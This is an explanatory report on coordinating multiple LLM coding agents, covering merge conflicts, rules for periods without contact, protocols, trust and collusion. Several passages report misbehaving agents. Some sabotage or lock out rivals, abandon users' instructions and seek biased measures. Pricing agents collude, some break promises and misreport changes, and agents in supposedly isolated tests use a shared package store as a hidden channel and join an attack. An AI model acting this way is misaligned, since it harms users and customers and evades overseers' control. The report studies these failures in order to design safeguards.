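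Sharing information can also make a team's attempts less varied. *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery* (2026) shows that pooling information can improve a group's common choice while removing independent attempts that might have succeeded when that choice was wrong. Suppose three agents each have a 40 percent chance of finding the cause of a bug. If their attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. If they pool their clues and all pursue one theory, sharing improves their chances only if that theory is right more than 78 percent of the time.

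Copies of one model may have little variety to begin with. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents at once, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) uses instructions to keep agents' approaches different. Each agent must declare an approach that no other agent has claimed, adopt a peer's approach only if its results are clearly better, and even then keep one variation of its own.

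### Two coding agents out of contact for a day

Suppose agents A and B maintain an online shop, each in its own copy of the code, and have no contact from one morning until the next. A is speeding up the shop by keeping recently read prices in memory. B is building a tool that changes many prices at once.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of how good work can clash. Agent A alters a shop's existing update function so that changing a price also clears the old one from memory. Agent B cannot see this change, and its tool bypasses the function by writing new prices straight to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without conflict in the text. But the old price can stay in memory when B's tool changes it, so the shop may charge 100 for an item that the tool has reduced to 80.

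One rule agreed beforehand would have prevented this: every price change goes through the update function. B's tool would then have called that function for each item, and A's version would have cleared each old price. The agents could sort the rest of their day's work in the same way:

| Task | What to do during the gap |
|---|---|
| Investigating bugs, writing tests, building self-contained features | Continue |
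| Changing functions that both agents use | Follow the default: add new functions, but do not rename or remove old ones |
| Editing the shared settings file | Only the agreed owner edits it, and the other notes the changes it wants |
| Deleting customer data, releasing a new version to the public | Wait for contact |

When no rule covers a task, an agent can compare the expected losses from waiting and from going ahead. Suppose B wants to build on a function that A may be rewriting, and waiting would waste six hours of B's time. If B goes ahead, it has a 30 percent chance of having to redo two hours' work, an expected loss of 0.6 hours, so it should continue. But if B wants to delete a column of data that would take 1,000 hours to rebuild, even a 1 percent chance of a mistake is an expected loss of ten hours, which is more than the six lost by waiting, so it should wait.

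Rules agreed in advance prevent conflicts between agents better than warnings do. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared the two in nine scripted scenarios. Without coordination, there were 13 merge conflicts. With a system that warned agents about clashes, there were still 12, because agents working at the same time got the warnings after they had made their edits. With a planner that never scheduled clashing edits together, there were none.

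Two coding agents may not stay in touch even when they have a working link. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests from different people. Some pairs had to change the same code in ways that would clash unless someone deliberately combined the changes. Others had to build parts that fitted together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, and how many tokens it used on the clashing changes compared with a single agent.

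| Arrangement | Clashing edits | Parts that must fit | Tokens, clashing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| One after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

The agents usually discussed the right code, but they left about a third of their messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Success on clashing edits rose to 56 percent when each agent also saw the other's request. In 85 percent of those conversations, the agents named an owner for the disputed code. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the rest, although it may have been easier to name an owner in the simpler cases.

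When A and B regain contact, they should do the following before they merge anything:

1. Each says which version of the code it started from, what it changed and why, what it tried without success, and what it has promised to anyone else.
2. Each describes every shared function whose name, inputs, results or rules it has changed.
3. Each lists what only it knows before either proposes a solution.
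4. One agent adds its work to the shared code, and then the other adapts its own work to fit.
5. They run both sets of tests on the combined code, and write new tests for places where the two changes meet.

Xia and colleagues provide evidence for the second step. They built tasks around 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework, in which one change altered a function that the other relied on. Agents that could not see that change wrote code that failed after merging in 97 percent of runs. A short, accurate description of the finished change prevented 82 percent of the failures. But the agents had the description before they wrote their code, whereas B will have to revise a day's worth of code it has already written. Such clashes may also be rare in reviewed code, since only one of 834 runs based on real pairs of Django changes produced one.

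The third step guards against a failure Anthropic found in groups of four agents. Each group had to choose between two options, and the facts all its members shared pointed to the wrong one. Single agents with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time.

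When agents work one after the other, the second may overwrite the first one's work. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, this happened in 23 percent of handoffs with clashing edits. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because they mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own task. The second agent therefore needs to know why the first made each change, and should run the first agent's tests after every edit.

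The fifth step matters because A's and B's own tests may all pass even though the shop is faulty. A would have tested single price changes, and B would have checked the database. To find the fault, a test has to read a price, change it with B's tool and read it again.

### Choosing how to stay in contact

A designer can give agents more contact or make their work depend less on each other's, as with robot plans that have low total correlation. For the clashing edits, agents that exchanged messages used 21 to 39 percent more tokens than agents working unaware of each other, and their success rose by only four to six points. Agents that work on separate files need fewer messages, but some improvements require changes to several agents' files. Taking turns was far more successful and used hardly any extra tokens, but it takes longer, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other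 99.

For agents with one owner, fixed check-ins are easier to plan around than unpredictable ones. It helps to tie them to decisions instead of the clock, for example by reading all messages before the first edit and again before merging. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two of four agents each held half of a calculation. All four could write to the same store, but nobody told them that they shared it. When their instructions included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without that sentence, they did so in one run out of 50, because they looked at the store only once, before the others had written anything.

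Unpredictable checks deter cheating better than predictable ones, as the formulas for random contact showed. An owner can set fixed times for exchanging work and also randomly audit what the agents have done.

Agents can also either trust each other's reports or demand evidence. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25 percent of their joint tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both parts. Agents broke promises and reported changes that their partners couldn't check. The newer agents that Mediratta and colleagues tested often tried to keep their agreements and still failed, so evidence is useful even between honest partners. If agent A reports that its tests pass, it can name the exact version of the code so that agent B can run the tests too. Checking everything takes time, though, and trust is enough when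 a mistake would be easy to undo.

Finally, agents can follow a formal protocol instead of writing to each other freely. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) let a developer describe all the messages in a job once, and derive each agent's instructions from that description. They prove that the agents cannot deadlock. The description assigns each choice to one agent, which tells the others what they need to know. For instance, a planner that decides a plan needs no review has to tell the agent that would otherwise wait for the reviewer's comments.

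The proof does not cover the quality of the comments. It also assumes that messages on each channel arrive in order and do not get lost, so agents on an unreliable link still need time limits and defaults. Free language lets agents report things the designer did not foresee. A reasonable compromise is to require fixed fields for the version, owner, decision and deadline, and allow free text for the explanation. The receiver can then reject a message with a missing field, which would catch some of the silent failures that Zhou and colleagues found.

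### When the agents have different owners

Agents with different owners may have conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, sometimes after one had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

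Agents may settle a conflict in a way their owners don't want. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Companies whose agents share a system therefore need to agree beforehand what an agent may concede and when it must stop and ask a person.

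Each company also has to decide how much to trust the other's agent. Hu and colleagues point out that proving who sent a message does not make its content safe, since a genuine partner can pass on a malicious instruction. An agent should treat a partner's message as information, not as an order, and record the source when it stores the content. Overlapping reports also help. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

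Agents in open groups, where members can join and leave, can judge each other's reliability without a central authority. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent estimates how reliable every other agent is and cuts off those that appear malicious. But a high estimate can go out of date if the owner changes the agent or the agent's goals drift, and an agent might earn trust on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one. The limits on how long agents can go between contacts also still apply.

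### Cooperation that others do not want

As the gap formulas showed, the conditions that sustain useful cooperation also sustain price collusion. Pricing programs meet those conditions easily because they can see each other's prices and respond within moments.

Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents with identical costs sell goods, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. A price that stays well above cost is stronger evidence of collusion than equal prices, since competition also pushes sellers of identical goods towards one price.

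Banning messages between pricing programs is therefore not enough to prevent collusion. Regulators can also encourage new sellers or make price changes less frequent, both of which make collusion harder in Ivaldi and colleagues' model. Hiding prices from rival sellers would make undercutting harder to detect, but if customers cannot see the prices either, they cannot compare them.

Agents may also find a channel that nobody meant to give them. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI tests used a shared store of software packages as a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Abrahamsson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which two agents each had half of a calculation. Both agents got the right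 answer in 49 of 50 runs when they shared a store, and in none when each had a private one. An owner who wants agents to work independently has to separate or monitor every place where one agent can write and another can read.
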